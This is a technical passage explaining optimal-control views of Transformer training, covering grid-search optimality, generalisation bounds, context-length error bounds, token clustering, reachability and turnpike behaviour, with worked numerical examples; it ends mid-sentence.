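The experiment used a two-layer network, with 35 training sequences and 15 test sequences of four tokens each. The grid settings were $n=10$ and $\ell=20$. As the grid for the weights became finer, the average loss fell on both the training and test sequences.

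The fall in training loss is largely expected. If each finer grid contains the coarser one, the best choice on the finer grid can't be worse, apart from rounding errors in the states. The result shows that the algorithm works as intended on a small problem. It doesn't show an advantage over ordinary training, because the experiment doesn't compare the algorithm with gradient descent.

In another test, with 25 sequences, the authors kept the grid for the weights fixed and refined the other two grids. The difference between the quantised model's loss and the true loss shrank in both cases, as the theorem predicts. With four tokens, the measure grid can cause an error only when $\ell$ is not a multiple of four, so it caused none in the main experiment, where $\ell=20$.

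The experiments had to use little data, few parameters and weight matrices below full rank. The reduced rank may have limited the network's performance, because the most direct way to reproduce the target's scores is to make the product of the query and key matrices proportional to the identity matrix, which requires full rank.

### How close is this to trying everything?

The number of states shows why the experiment had to be so small. Suppose the state grid has 40 points, for example 10 vectors at each of four positions. With $\ell = 20$, the number of possible measures for one sequence is

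$$\binom{59}{20} \approx 2.8\times 10^{15}.$$

Algorithm 1, as written, loops over every combination for all 35 training sequences, which is about $10^{540}$ cases. Most of these could never occur, because a real sequence has exactly one token at each position and only $10^4$ of these measures meet that condition. Looping over only those measures would still leave $10^{140}$ combinations for 35 sequences.

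In practice, the program avoids this by first working out which states the training data can reach and ignoring the rest. The data start in a single known state, so if the weight grid has $R$ settings per layer, at most $R^t$ states are reachable after $t$ layers.

This makes the experiment feasible, but it also brings the method close to brute force. A network with $T$ layers has $R^T$ possible weight sequences, and the program may have to examine that many final states. With 10 settings and two layers, testing all 100 sequences separately takes 200 layer calculations. Building the tree of reachable states takes 110, because sequences that begin with the same weights share their first layer. For deeper networks, sharing divides the work by roughly the number of layers, but the work still grows exponentially with depth.

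Dynamic programming saves more computation when different weights lead to the same state. In the small network with weights −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the 25 pairs of weights produce only 10 different outputs. If the network had a third layer, dynamic programming would try that layer's five weights on 10 states instead of 25. In a Transformer, two settings of the weights lead to the same state only if they send every token of every training sequence to the same grid point. Except when different weights compute the same function, this becomes rare as the training set grows and the grid gets finer. A coarser grid makes more settings lead to the same state, but it also makes the model less accurate.

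The number of settings per layer is an even greater obstacle. If each weight could take only two values, a layer with 6.5 million weights would have $2^{6{,}500{,}000}$ possible settings, a number with almost two million digits. Akman and colleagues acknowledge that searching such a grid is infeasible even at low precision and with few layers. They present the method as a companion to the theory, not as a scalable training algorithm or a competitor to gradient descent.

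### What the existence theorem adds

The grid method can't train real networks, so the paper's claim about optimality depends mainly on its proof that optimal weights exist. That proof doesn't need dynamic programming.

Akman and colleagues argue that their guarantee of optimality is still valuable. Several earlier papers proved that a Transformer can represent a wide range of functions, but the existence of suitable weights doesn't mean that training finds them. They say their guarantee "closes a significant gap", since gradient methods don't guarantee a global optimum. In principle it does, because if some weights reach a loss of zero, a procedure that finds a global minimum will too. But this is true of any such procedure, including trying every setting on a fine enough grid, and the gap remains open for networks of practical size.

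The assumption of compactness also matters because some losses have no minimum without it. Consider a classifier with a single weight $w$ and the loss $\ln(1+e^{-w})$, a simple case of the loss used for language models. The loss is about 0.0067 at $w=5$ and 0.000045 at $w=10$, and it keeps falling without ever reaching zero. If the designer limits the weight to 10, the optimal control is 10, and if the limit is 20, the optimal control is 20. The theorem would then guarantee an optimum, but its location would depend entirely on an arbitrary limit.

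### Recognising an optimum

Gradient descent may still find nearly optimal weights, and sometimes one can confirm this without a global search. Squared error is never negative, so a training loss of 0.001 is within 0.001 of the lowest possible loss, however the weights were found. A network large enough to fit all its training examples can reach a loss this low.

The test is inconclusive when training stops with the loss well above zero, because the loss alone doesn't show whether a better solution exists. In the additive network with inputs 1 and 3, local training stops at a loss of 1, and it took a separate calculation to show that this is the lowest possible loss. In the multiplying network, local training also stops at (−2, −2), where the loss is 9, even though a much better solution exists elsewhere.

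For language models, it is usually unclear whether training has found optimal controls. The same words can have several continuations in the training text, and a model can't assign a probability of one to all of them, so its lowest possible loss is above zero. This minimum depends on the text and on what the architecture can represent. Without a good estimate of it, a developer can't tell how much of a trained model's loss comes from imperfect training.

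Training on small batches makes even a stationary point hard to reach exactly. Each update uses the costates of only a few examples, so the weights can keep moving even when the average gradient over the full training set is zero. Li and colleagues note that with a large enough random batch, the average Hamiltonian is close to that of the full set, but the two can still differ.

### Do developers want the optimum?

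Developers often choose not to minimise the training loss. They care about how the network performs on new inputs, and they use the training loss as a measurable substitute.

Regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, changes the training objective. In the multiplying network, the penalty $w_0^2+w_1^2$ lowered the optimal output from 4 to about 3.5. The new weights minimise the penalised loss but not the original one, so whether weights are optimal depends on the cost used. Akman and colleagues limit the weights instead of penalising them, so their optimum generally differs from the one obtained with a penalty.

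*Early stopping* is harder to reconcile with optimal control. The developer monitors the loss on examples held out of the training set and stops when it no longer improves, even if the training loss is still falling. The gradient of the training loss is then usually not zero, so the weights fail even the first-order condition for an optimum. Choosing the number of updates to minimise the held-out loss could be treated as a different control problem, in which each step is a training update instead of a layer.

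The loss also only approximates the developer's goal. A language model that minimises the next-token loss imitates its training text, including the mistakes in it, while its developer probably wants correct and useful answers. Optimal controls could therefore reproduce those mistakes more faithfully than suboptimal ones.

For a network trained by gradient descent, "optimal control" therefore describes the method better than the result. The program computes costates exactly as control theory prescribes and uses them to improve an open-loop sequence of controls. This procedure does not guarantee that the final sequence is optimal, and the developer may have stopped it early on purpose.

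## How well do fixed weights serve inputs outside the training data?

Weights that are optimal for the training data become nearly optimal for new inputs as the training set grows, provided the new inputs come from the same distribution. Akman and colleagues prove this for their model and also bound the error for a finite training set. However, the bound needs far more examples than any real data set contains, so it doesn't explain why trained Transformers often work well on new inputs.

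The additive network with two layers shows how weights that are best for the training data can do worse on other inputs. It adds the same two controls to every input, and its target is always 0. Suppose half of all the inputs it will receive are 1 and half are 3. The best weights then add up to −2, with an average loss of 1. A training sample of four inputs might be 1, 1, 1 and 3. Their average is 1.5, so the best weights for this sample add up to −1.5. These weights have an average loss of 0.75 on the sample but 1.25 over all inputs. The *excess cost* is the average loss over all inputs minus the lowest that any weights could achieve, here 1.25 − 1 = 0.25.

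### A data set as one starting state

In the lifted problem, the state is a list of $K$ measures, one for each training sequence, so data sets of different sizes have different kinds of state. Akman and colleagues remove this dependence by lifting a second time. They pair each input measure $\mu^k$ with its label measure $\nu^k$ and describe the whole data set as one probability distribution over such pairs:

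$$P = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta_{(\mu^k,\nu^k)}.$$

Each layer moves the input half of every pair with the map $\Phi$ and leaves the label half alone. If $\Phi_T(\mu,U)$ is the result of applying all $T$ layers with weights $U$, the cost of those weights is

$$V(P,U)=\int W_{2,\lambda}\big(\Phi_T(\mu,U),\nu\big)^2\,dP(\mu,\nu).$$

When $P$ is a finite data set, the average loss over $P$ is the training loss. Replacing $P$ with the true distribution $P_*$ gives the average loss over everything the network might receive. A set of 35 training sequences and the true distribution are therefore two possible starting states of the same system. The state now includes the labels, as in the 2018 formulation by E and colleagues.

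Generalisation depends on how well a plan made for one starting state works from another. The developer computes the weights for the training distribution $P$, and the finished network applies them to the true distribution $P_*$. In the first two-step example, a plan made for a start at 1 missed its target by 1 when the system started at 2. The feedback policy would choose the right weights for $P_*$, but it needs $P_*$ as input, and $P_*$ is unknown.

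### What happens as the data grow

Suppose a series of data sets $P_1, P_2, \dots$ approaches $P_*$, and $U_r$ are optimal weights for $P_r$. The consistency theorem of Akman and colleagues states that

$$V(P_*,U_r)\;\to\;\min_U V(P_*,U).$$

Here "approaches" means that the average of every continuous function of an input-label pair converges to its true average. Independent samples from $P_*$ have this property with probability one.

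For a single fixed $U$, the training loss converges to the true loss by the definition of convergence. But the optimal weights change with each data set and may fit the accidents of that sample, so the proof needs convergence for all allowed weights at once. It uses compactness to get this. For any tolerance, there is a finite list of weight sequences such that every allowed sequence has nearly the same loss as one on the list, whatever the input. Convergence for every sequence on the list then gives convergence for all allowed weights at once.

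The weights themselves don't have to converge. In the additive network, (−1, −1) and (−1.5, −0.5) are equally good for inputs 1 and 3, so training on larger and larger samples could switch between them. The paper proves only that some subsequence of the weights converges to an optimum for $P_*$.

Because the convergence covers all allowed weights, it also applies to those found by gradient descent. If their training loss is always within 0.1 of the minimum, their true loss will be within about 0.1 of its own minimum once there are enough training examples. The theorem doesn't give the number of examples needed.

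### A bound for a finite training set

Akman and colleagues calculate such a number in their July 2026 follow-up. They measure the distance between two data distributions by $W_1$, the smallest average distance mass must move to turn one into the other. In the example above, moving a quarter of the mass from 1 to 3 turns the sample into the true distribution, so $W_1 = 0.25\times 2 = 0.5$.

The proof first shows that a small change in the data distribution can make only a limited change in the cost. For all allowed weights,

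$$|V(P,U)-V(P_*,U)|\le L\,W_1(P,P_*),\qquad L=B\max\{1,L_\Phi^{\,T}\}.$$

As before, $L_\Phi$ limits how much one layer can magnify the distance between two measures. The factor $B$ comes from the squares in the loss. Since $a^2-b^2=(a-b)(a+b)$, the change in a squared error is at most the change in the error times $B$, the largest possible sum of two errors.

Now suppose that $W_1(P,P_*)\le\rho$. Let $\hat U$ be optimal for the training data and $U_*$ optimal for the true distribution. Then

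$$V(P_*,\hat U)\le V(P,\hat U)+L\rho\le V(P,U_*)+L\rho\le V(P_*,U_*)+2L\rho.$$

The first and last steps use the bound on the change in cost. The middle step holds because $\hat U$ minimizes the training loss. So the excess cost is at most $2L\rho$.

To find $\rho$, the authors use the quantised version of the model, in which a pair of measures can take only finitely many values. Let $G$ be the number of possible pairs and $D$ the largest distance between two of them. With probability at least $1-\eta$, $K$ independent training examples give a distance of at most

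$$\rho=\frac D2\sqrt{\frac GK}+D\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2K}}.$$

The first term bounds the average distance between the sample and the true distribution. If a pair has probability $p$, its share of the sample typically differs from $p$ by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. Over all $G$ pairs, these differences add up to at most $\sqrt{G/K}$ on average. Half of that total is surplus, which has to move a distance of at most $D$ to pairs with a deficit.

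The second term allows for an unlucky sample. Replacing one training example changes $W_1$ by at most $D/K$, so McDiarmid's inequality limits how far $W_1$ is likely to rise above its average.

The additive network shows how loose the first step can be. Its inputs lie between 1 and 3 and its two controls can shift them by up to 3 in total, so the final error is at most 6 and $B=12$. Shifting all inputs by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged, so $L_\Phi=1$ and $L=12$. With the actual distance of 0.5, the bound on the excess cost is $2\times12\times0.5=12$, while the true excess cost was 0.25.

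### How many examples does the bound require?

No two distributions on the grid can be further apart than $D$, so the bound on the distance is informative only when $\rho$ is below $D$. The first term alone equals $D$ when $K=G/4$. It falls to $D/2$ when there are as many samples as grid points, and to 1% of $D$ when there are 2,500 samples per grid point.

The grid in the previous section's example allows about $2.8\times10^{15}$ measures per sequence, and so about $7.8\times10^{30}$ input-label pairs. It would take about that many training examples to bring the first term down to $D/2$.

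Counting only the $10^4$ measures that a real sequence can have reduces this number to $10^8$ pairs. If each input had only one possible label, $10^4$ pairs would remain. Even then, the first term would still be $D/2$ with $10^4$ training examples, which is as many examples as there are possible inputs. With the same number of examples and 95% confidence, the second term is only about $0.012D$.

Depth makes the bound worse still. With the previous section's minimum of $2\sqrt2$ for $L_\Phi$, a network with 32 layers has a factor of at least

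$$(2\sqrt2)^{32}=2^{48}\approx 2.8\times10^{14}.$$

Since $\rho$ shrinks only with the square root of $K$, offsetting this factor would take $2^{96}$ times as many examples. (The July paper uses constants from an earlier version of the first paper, where the minimum is $\sqrt2$ per layer, or about 65,000 for 32 layers.)

A trained network may magnify differences much less than this, because $L_\Phi$ is set by the worst weights the designer allows. In the multiplying network, weights between −2 and 2 include one that triples every distance. The worst-case factor for 32 such layers is therefore $3^{32}$, even if training finds weights that shrink distances at every layer.

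The results so far apply to the quantised model. Extending them to the original model adds the rounding errors described in the previous section. Finer grids reduce these errors but increase $G$, so the number of training examples has to grow faster than the grids do.

### What the bound can and cannot explain

Under this bound, the excess cost falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt K$ for a fixed grid and architecture. The proof doesn't require a convex loss. It also doesn't require a penalty on the weights, unlike a related bound by Kan and colleagues for training with an optimal-transport penalty. It does require the states and weights to lie in compact sets, so, as Akman and colleagues acknowledge, the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for an arbitrary Transformer trained without such limits.

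Better constants alone would not explain generalisation in large networks. The paper cites experiments in which standard deep networks fit randomly assigned labels. Such a network has a training loss near zero, but its squared error on new examples is at least the variance of the labels, because the inputs contain no information about them. For a bound of this type to be valid, $L\rho$ must be at least as large as the gap between the two. But $L\rho$ depends on the architecture, the grid and the number of examples, not on whether the labels are random, so it is just as large when the same network trains on meaningful labels and generalises well.

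A bound can separate the two cases only if it uses something about the particular data or the trained weights. Some other approaches do this, for example by using the size of the weights. The July paper also cites such a bound for Transformers, by Trauger and Tewari, that does not depend on the length of the input, whereas $G$ grows rapidly with length.

### Training against an adversary

The bounds above assume that users' inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. If the developer expects them to differ, one option is to choose weights for the worst distribution within some distance $\rho$ of the data:

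$$\min_U\;\max_{P':\,W_1(P',P)\le\rho}\;V(P',U).$$

*Distributionally robust optimisation* treats training as a game in which the developer chooses the weights and an adversary then shifts the data distribution to maximise the loss.

Suppose the additive network has training inputs 1 and 3, and the adversary can move inputs anywhere between 1 and 5 with $\rho=0.2$. The most damaging move shifts a tenth of the total mass from 3 to 5. Ordinary training gives a total shift of −2, and the adversary's move raises its loss from 1 to 1.8. Robust training gives a shift of −2.2, which raises the loss on the training data to 1.04 but lowers the worst-case loss to 1.76.

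The robust weights are still a fixed plan. The network applies −2.2 whether or not the inputs have shifted, so the extra 0.04 remains even if users' inputs match the training data.

Akman and colleagues prove that robust weights exist in their model. They also show that these weights become optimal for the true distribution if $\rho$ shrinks as the data grow, but slowly enough that the probability of the true distribution staying within the adversary's reach approaches one. For a finite sample, their bound on the excess cost is $2L\rho$, the same as for ordinary training, so they don't prove that robust training generalises better when the data distribution stays the same. The advantage of robust training is that it protects against a shift, but the developer has to decide in advance how large a shift to allow for.

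### How much context does a fixed network need?

A language model with fixed weights can use only the text in its context window. In their October 2026 paper on next-token prediction, Akman and colleagues ask how much accuracy the model loses by ignoring earlier text.

They assume that a hidden process with finitely many states produces the text through a noisy channel. Every hidden state must be able to produce every token, and small changes in a token may change its probability only slightly. The hidden process is Markov of order $N$, meaning that its next state depends only on the previous $N$ states. (In this part of the section, $N$ is no longer the number of tokens.) For a context of $M$ tokens, the average difference between the best prediction from the context and the best prediction from the full history is at most

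$$\alpha^{\lfloor M/N\rfloor},\qquad \alpha=(1-\delta_T)(2-\delta_Q).$$

The exponent is the number of complete $N$-token blocks in the context. The difference between two predictions is their *total variation distance*, the largest gap between their probabilities for the same event.

The numbers $\delta_T$ and $\delta_Q$ are *Dobrushin coefficients*, which measure how quickly the influence of the process's past fades. When $N=1$, $\delta_T$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two current states. The overlap is the sum, over next states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Suppose three states follow a cycle, and the process moves to the next state in the cycle with probability 2/3, stays where it is with probability 1/6, and moves to the third state with probability 1/6. Any two of these distributions overlap by 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6, so $\delta_T=1/2$. The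 coefficient $\delta_Q$ measures the overlap between the token distributions of different hidden states in the same way.

If $\delta_Q$ is also 1/2, then $\alpha=0.75$, and the error bound is about 0.1 for a context of 8 tokens and 0.01 for 16 tokens.

The bound is useful only if $\alpha$ is below 1. A process that follows the cycle without exception is easy to predict, but it has $\delta_T=0$, so $\alpha$ is at least 1. Tokens that reveal more about the current hidden state also weaken the bound, because they lower $\delta_Q$. The proof relies on the process forgetting its past and doesn't make use of what the tokens reveal. A second result in the paper covers cases like the cycle. If the tokens distinguish the hidden states well enough, the error still goes to zero as the context grows, but at an unknown rate.

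Real text may not come from a process of any fixed order. For *stationary ergodic* sources, whose statistics stay constant and can be learned from one long sample, the paper bounds the error by $\sqrt{\Delta_M/2}$. $\Delta_M$ is how much less uncertain the next token would be if the unlimited past were known rather than only the last $M$ tokens. If this is 0.02 nats, the error is at most 0.1. The bound goes to zero as the context gets longer, but again without a general rate.

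### A network that stores every context

The paper also constructs a Transformer that comes arbitrarily close to the best prediction from $M$ tokens. This Transformer has $M+1$ layers with one attention head each. In each of the first $M$ layers, the last token attends almost entirely to one position and copies that token's value into a reserved place in its own vector. After $M$ layers, this vector contains the whole context. The feed-forward stage of the last layer then maps each possible context to its own prediction.

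That last stage is in effect a lookup table. With $R$ possible tokens and a context of $M$ tokens, it needs $R^M-1$ hidden units. For a context of eight tokens, that is 6,560 units with a vocabulary of three and about $4\times10^{37}$ with a vocabulary of 50,000. The construction proves that suitable fixed weights exist, but a practical language model can't work this way.

The weights in this construction are also tied to one source of text, because the table stores that source's probabilities and would be wrong for a new source. Akman and colleagues contrast this construction with a three-layer network by Rajaraman and colleagues for Markov sources without a hidden state. That network counts what followed earlier occurrences of the current context in the prompt, so the same weights can serve many sources.

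The error bound for the trained network is the sum of four terms, which account for limited context, rounding the tokens, the finite training set, and the architecture and weight grid. A longer context reduces the first term but requires more data. With three possible tokens and 95% confidence, the theorem requires at least 680,000 training examples for a context of 8 tokens and about 7.5 billion for 16. Training might succeed with fewer examples, but the theorem would not apply.

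### The simulations

Akman and colleagues tested how the loss depends on $\alpha$ in a two-layer network with a context of two tokens. The hidden process had three states. For each layer, the dynamic programming method searched 15,625 settings, with five possible values for each of six parameters. They gave $\delta_T$ and $\delta_Q$ six values each, from 0 to 1, and averaged three trials for each of the 36 combinations. Each training set had 98 examples, and the experiment took 90 hours.

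The average test loss was 2.84 in the quarter of the combinations with the highest $\alpha$ and 1.26 in the quarter with the lowest. Without one extreme result of 7.35, the high-$\alpha$ average was still 2.42. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but the lowest loss overall came from a fully deterministic process with $\alpha=2$, where the bound is uninformative.

Both average losses are higher than the $\ln 3\approx1.10$ that a model would get by giving each of three tokens a probability of 1/3. The theory concerns the accuracy lost by using a short context, whereas the experiment measured the total loss. When the process follows a nearly fixed cycle and the tokens are clear, a single token is almost enough to predict the next one, so the short context can't explain a high loss there. The paper suggests that the network sometimes made confident but wrong predictions,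 which this loss penalises heavily.

The simulations also do not meet the conditions of the main theorem. For a context of two tokens, the theorem uses three layers and at least 450 training examples, and it excludes deterministic tokens.

In another test, the authors increased the number of values each parameter could take from one to five. The test loss rose slightly between one and four values, staying within about 0.02 of 1.12, and fell only at five. The authors suggest that the loss may have risen because the extra values let the network overfit to chance features of the sample.

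## What has the control view shown about the structure of Transformers?

If layers are treated as time steps, a deep Transformer moves its tokens along paths that mathematicians can study like those of moving particles. Their results differ in what they assume about the weights. Clustering theorems assume that the weights are fixed, usually at very simple values, while reachability theorems assume that a designer can choose them. The predictions that depend on optimal weights also depend on adding a penalty to the training loss.

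### Tokens that cluster

*The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) proved that if every layer has the same weights, tokens tend to gather in clusters as depth goes to infinity. The starting tokens determine where the clusters form, and the eigenvalues of the value matrix $V$ determine the kind of limit the tokens approach.

Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, surveys later work on an even simpler model. It has one attention mechanism and no feed-forward stage, and the query, key and value matrices all equal the identity. Normalisation keeps every token on a sphere of radius 1, and the layers are so thin that depth becomes continuous:

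$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=P_{x_i}\Big(\sum_j a^{ij}x_j\Big).$$

The $a^{ij}$ are the usual attention proportions. The projection $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of the update that points towards or away from the centre of the sphere, so the token moves along the surface.

Each token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, which pulls them together. For two tokens on a circle, separated by an angle $\varphi$, the gap closes at the rate

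$$\frac{2\sin\varphi}{1+e^{\beta(1-\cos\varphi)}}.$$

Two tokens at exactly opposite points never move, but from any other start they meet. Similarly, a theorem shows that for any number of tokens in at least three dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends with all tokens at one point.

Merging can take very many layers. When two tokens are at right angles, the gap between them closes at a rate of about 0.54 per unit of depth if $\beta=1$, but only about 0.00009 if $\beta=10$, because each token then attends almost entirely to itself. With many tokens and a large $\beta$, nearby tokens merge first into clusters that stay apart for many layers. *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (2025) finds that these clusters merge one after another, at depths that grow exponentially with $\beta$.

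### Clusters under a causal mask

In models that generate text, the first token can attend only to itself. If the value matrix $V$ is the identity, the first token never moves, and the later tokens converge to it. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) also studies other value matrices, which make the first token move.

Suppose $V$ doubles a vector's first entry and leaves its second unchanged. As the first token moves on the circle, its second entry divided by its first shrinks as $e^{-t}$. The token therefore approaches (1, 0) if its first entry was positive at the start and (−1, 0) if it was negative. These are the two unit vectors along the direction that $V$ stretches most. Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that all the later tokens also approach one of these two points, forming two clusters.

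Real Transformers have different weights at every layer, which makes proofs harder. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe results for causal attention in which $V$ is symmetric but changes with depth. The direction that $V$ stretches most can then change too, and the tokens follow it as a moving cluster, which is looser when the direction changes faster.

In *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) extended the two-cluster result to weights that vary with depth. They prove that once the earlier tokens have settled, the next one comes arbitrarily close to one of the two points again and again, except on one exceptional path. The theorem requires $V$ to be symmetric with fixed eigenvectors, the product of the query and key matrices to have a special block structure, and the weights to settle as depth grows. The researchers say these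 conditions are unlikely to hold exactly in trained models.

Some such conditions are necessary, because tokens do not cluster for every choice of weights. In one example, weights that keep changing trap a token between the two points. In another, the largest eigenvalue of $V$ is negative, and tokens from a whole range of starting positions end up somewhere else.

### Do real networks cluster?

The best-known evidence comes from ALBERT, a language model whose layers all share one set of weights, as the early theorems assume. Rigollet reproduces histograms of the inner products between its token vectors at layers 0, 5, 30 and 48. The values concentrate near 1 as depth increases, so more pairs of these vectors point in almost the same direction. This size of ALBERT normally has 24 layers, so the histograms for layers 30 and 48 come from applying the shared layer more times than usual.

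Rodríguez Abella and colleagues report a similar test on GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B, which have different weights at each layer. They repeatedly fed the final token vectors back into the first layer and ran the whole network again, averaging the results over 100 prompts of 200 randomly chosen tokens each. All the tokens eventually aligned with the first one, both with and without the feed-forward stages.

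The same clustering appeared when random weights replaced the trained ones, so in these tests it doesn't depend on training, let alone on optimal weights.

But it also doesn't describe what the network normally does. When the experimenters passed an ordinary sentence through GPT-2 XL once and decoded the result, the output contained many different words. After two passes it consisted mostly of a few common words, and after four passes every position gave "The". GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so complete collapse took up to 192 layers. A network that collapsed after one pass would be useless, since it would make the same prediction at every position.

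At ordinary depth, tokens more plausibly form long-lived groups than a single cluster. Rigollet considers such groups desirable. Some designers also try to prevent collapse directly. The PIDformer architecture, for instance, adds feedback controllers to the Transformer blocks.

### Which outputs can the weights reach?

A designer who sets each layer's weights separately can move tokens in ways that constant weights can't. In control theory, *reachability* is the question of which final states some sequence of controls can produce. Tabuada and Gharesifard's theorem about carrying a finite set of samples to their targets is a reachability result.

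They also proved that a residual network, in the limit of thin layers, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs, not only at the samples. If the function has $n_1$ inputs and $o$ outputs, layers with $2\max\{n_1,o\}+1$ numbers are wide enough. The proof needs an activation function that satisfies a suitable quadratic differential equation, such as the common sigmoid function, whose derivative is $\sigma-\sigma^2$.

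Other theorems are about steering a whole probability distribution at once. They show that, for a given starting distribution and target, some weights bring the final distribution as close to the target as desired. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues note that researchers have recently applied the same techniques to attention. But matching a distribution is a weaker requirement than matching labels, unless each token carries a position tag, as in the lifted training problem.

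### Steering a bell curve

The problem becomes much simpler if the tokens follow a Gaussian distribution. Alcalde, Ji and Zuazua study this case in *Reachability and asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer dynamics*, using infinitely many tokens and a model with attention and a linear feed-forward stage.

In one dimension, let the tokens have mean $m$ and variance $s$. A token at $x$ gives a token at $y$ a weight proportional to $e^{Bxy}$, where $B$ combines the query and key weights. This reweighting leaves the bell curve's shape unchanged but shifts its average from $m$ to $m+sBx$. With value weight $v$ and feed-forward stage $ax+b$, the token therefore moves at speed

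$$ax+b+v(m+sBx).$$

The speed is linear in $x$, so the distribution stays Gaussian. Two equations describe it completely:

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=(a+v+vsB)\,m+b,\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=2as+2vBs^2.$$

In higher dimensions, the state is a vector of means and a covariance matrix, which records how far the tokens spread in each direction.

Alcalde and colleagues prove that weights that vary with depth can transform any Gaussian distribution of tokens into any other in a finite depth, provided the two covariance matrices have the same rank. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the tokens spread, and no choice of weights in this model can change it at any finite depth. For example, tokens spread over a plane can move to another plane, but they can't fill three-dimensional space or shrink onto a line.

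Suppose the tokens start with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target at depth 1 is mean 3 and variance 4. The designer can set $v=0$, $a=\ln 2\approx0.69$ and $b=3\ln2\approx2.08$. The variance then grows by a factor of $e^{2a}=4$, and the mean reaches 3.

This solution doesn't use attention. Such a solution exists in any dimension, because the linear feed-forward stage alone can transform one Gaussian into another of the same rank. The theorem therefore gives little information about what attention contributes.

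The paper's proof keeps attention but uses the feed-forward stage to cancel part of its effect. It first defines some of the weights by a feedback rule, as functions of the current covariance, and then follows that rule from the known starting distribution. Akman and colleagues convert a policy to a plan in the same way.

Limits on the weights shrink the reachable set. With attention off and $a$ restricted to values between −1 and 1, the variance at depth 1 can only lie between about 0.14 and 7.4. Alcalde and colleagues warn that a control might be physically infeasible when the target is near the edge of the reachable set.

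If the weights are constant, the sign of $vB$ largely determines how the variance changes with depth. With $a=0$ and a starting variance of 1, the variance at depth $t$ is $1/(1-2vBt)$. For $vB=-1$ it shrinks towards zero, so the tokens gather at one point. For $vB=1$ it becomes infinite at depth 0.5, as the model has no normalisation to prevent this.

To test how well the Gaussian description fits real networks, the researchers passed random Gaussian vectors through ModernBERT, a 22-layer language model, and Tiny-DeiT, a 12-layer image model. The distribution of the vectors stayed fairly close to Gaussian in the early and middle layers but departed from it in the deeper ones. The test shows how the layers transform noise rather than actual text or images.

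Reachability shows only that suitable weights exist. In the earlier network with two multiplying layers, the target is reachable, but local training can get stuck at (−2, −2). A Gaussian result also covers only one starting distribution and one target, whereas a language model must answer many prompts correctly with a single set of weights.

### Waiting in the middle layers

The *turnpike property*, unlike clustering and reachability, is a prediction about optimal controls. Over a long run, an optimal trajectory often moves quickly to a state it can hold with little penalty, stays near it for most of the run, and leaves only near the end. The name comes from long car journeys, where it makes sense to join the motorway early and leave it late, even if it isn't on the direct route.

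Suppose each layer halves a number and then adds its control:

$$x_{t+1}=\frac{x_t}{2}+u_t.$$

The number starts at 1 and must equal 1 again after ten layers, and the designer wants to minimize the sum of squared controls. The halving represents attention pulling tokens together.

| Layer $t$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State $x_t$ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
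| Control $u_t$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.75 | |

Under the best plan, the number falls towards 0, which adds almost nothing to the objective being minimized, and the controls push it back up in the last few layers. Pushing earlier would be wasteful because each later layer would halve the effect. The controls are proportional to the costate, which halves at every step of the backward pass.

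Another plan is to apply 0.5 at every layer, which keeps the number at 1 throughout. Its sum of squares is 2.5, compared with 0.75 for the best plan. But if the designer cares only about the final state, both plans are optimal. The plateau near 0 appears only because large controls are penalized.

The training problem of Akman and colleagues has no such cost, so their theory doesn't predict a turnpike. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) adds such a cost by penalising the squared size of the weights. Under plain gradient descent, this penalty is equivalent to *weight decay*, which developers commonly use to train Transformers.

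The model has infinitely many tokens, a little random noise, and the same attention weights at every layer. Training changes only the feed-forward stages. Without them, attention drives the tokens towards one of two clustered states.

In a deep network with the best feed-forward weights, the tokens provably stay near the clustered states through the middle layers. The gap between the tokens and these states shrinks exponentially with distance from the two ends of the network. In the last layers, the feed-forward stages can pull the tokens away from the cluster to reduce the loss.

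Isobe and colleagues also show that if the tokens start in the clustered state, a single step of gradient descent is enough to produce this late escape, so it doesn't require fully optimal weights. Simulations suggest that the three phases also occur without noise, though the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### Do redundant layers support the turnpike?

A turnpike might explain why engineers can sometimes delete layers from a trained language model without much harm. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed up to about half the layers from some open models before the models' accuracy at answering questions fell sharply. They repaired the damage with a small amount of further training.

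The ten-layer example shows how this could happen. Deleting the fifth layer from the best plan changes the final number by only about 0.0005, but deleting the last layer halves it.

But redundant layers don't show that a network is following a turnpike. Deleting any layer from the constant plan changes nothing, because each layer maps 1 to 1. Yet that plan isn't optimal when the objective penalizes controls, and its state never goes near 0. Layers might also be redundant because the network has more than its task needs, or because several do the same job.

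Training versions of a model at several depths with the same weight decay would give better evidence. If there is a turnpike, extra layers should mostly lengthen the plateau, and removing the weight decay should weaken it.

Existing measurements of token vectors are mixed. ALBERT's tokens cluster, but its histograms show the clustering still increasing at layer 48, with no sign of an escape. In the test with Gaussian noise, a typical coordinate in ModernBERT spread out with depth rather than settling into a tight cluster. Neither test was designed to detect a turnpike, and neither model meets the theorem's assumptions.

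### Penalising movement

Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures*, penalise the movement of the tokens instead of the size of the weights. Their model, the OT-Transformer, takes all the blocks of an existing Transformer as one function $f$ and applies it repeatedly in small steps:

$$X_{m+1}=X_m+\Delta t\,f(X_m,t_m;\theta).$$

$X_m$ contains the token vectors, and $\theta$ contains the weights, which are the same at every step. Training minimises

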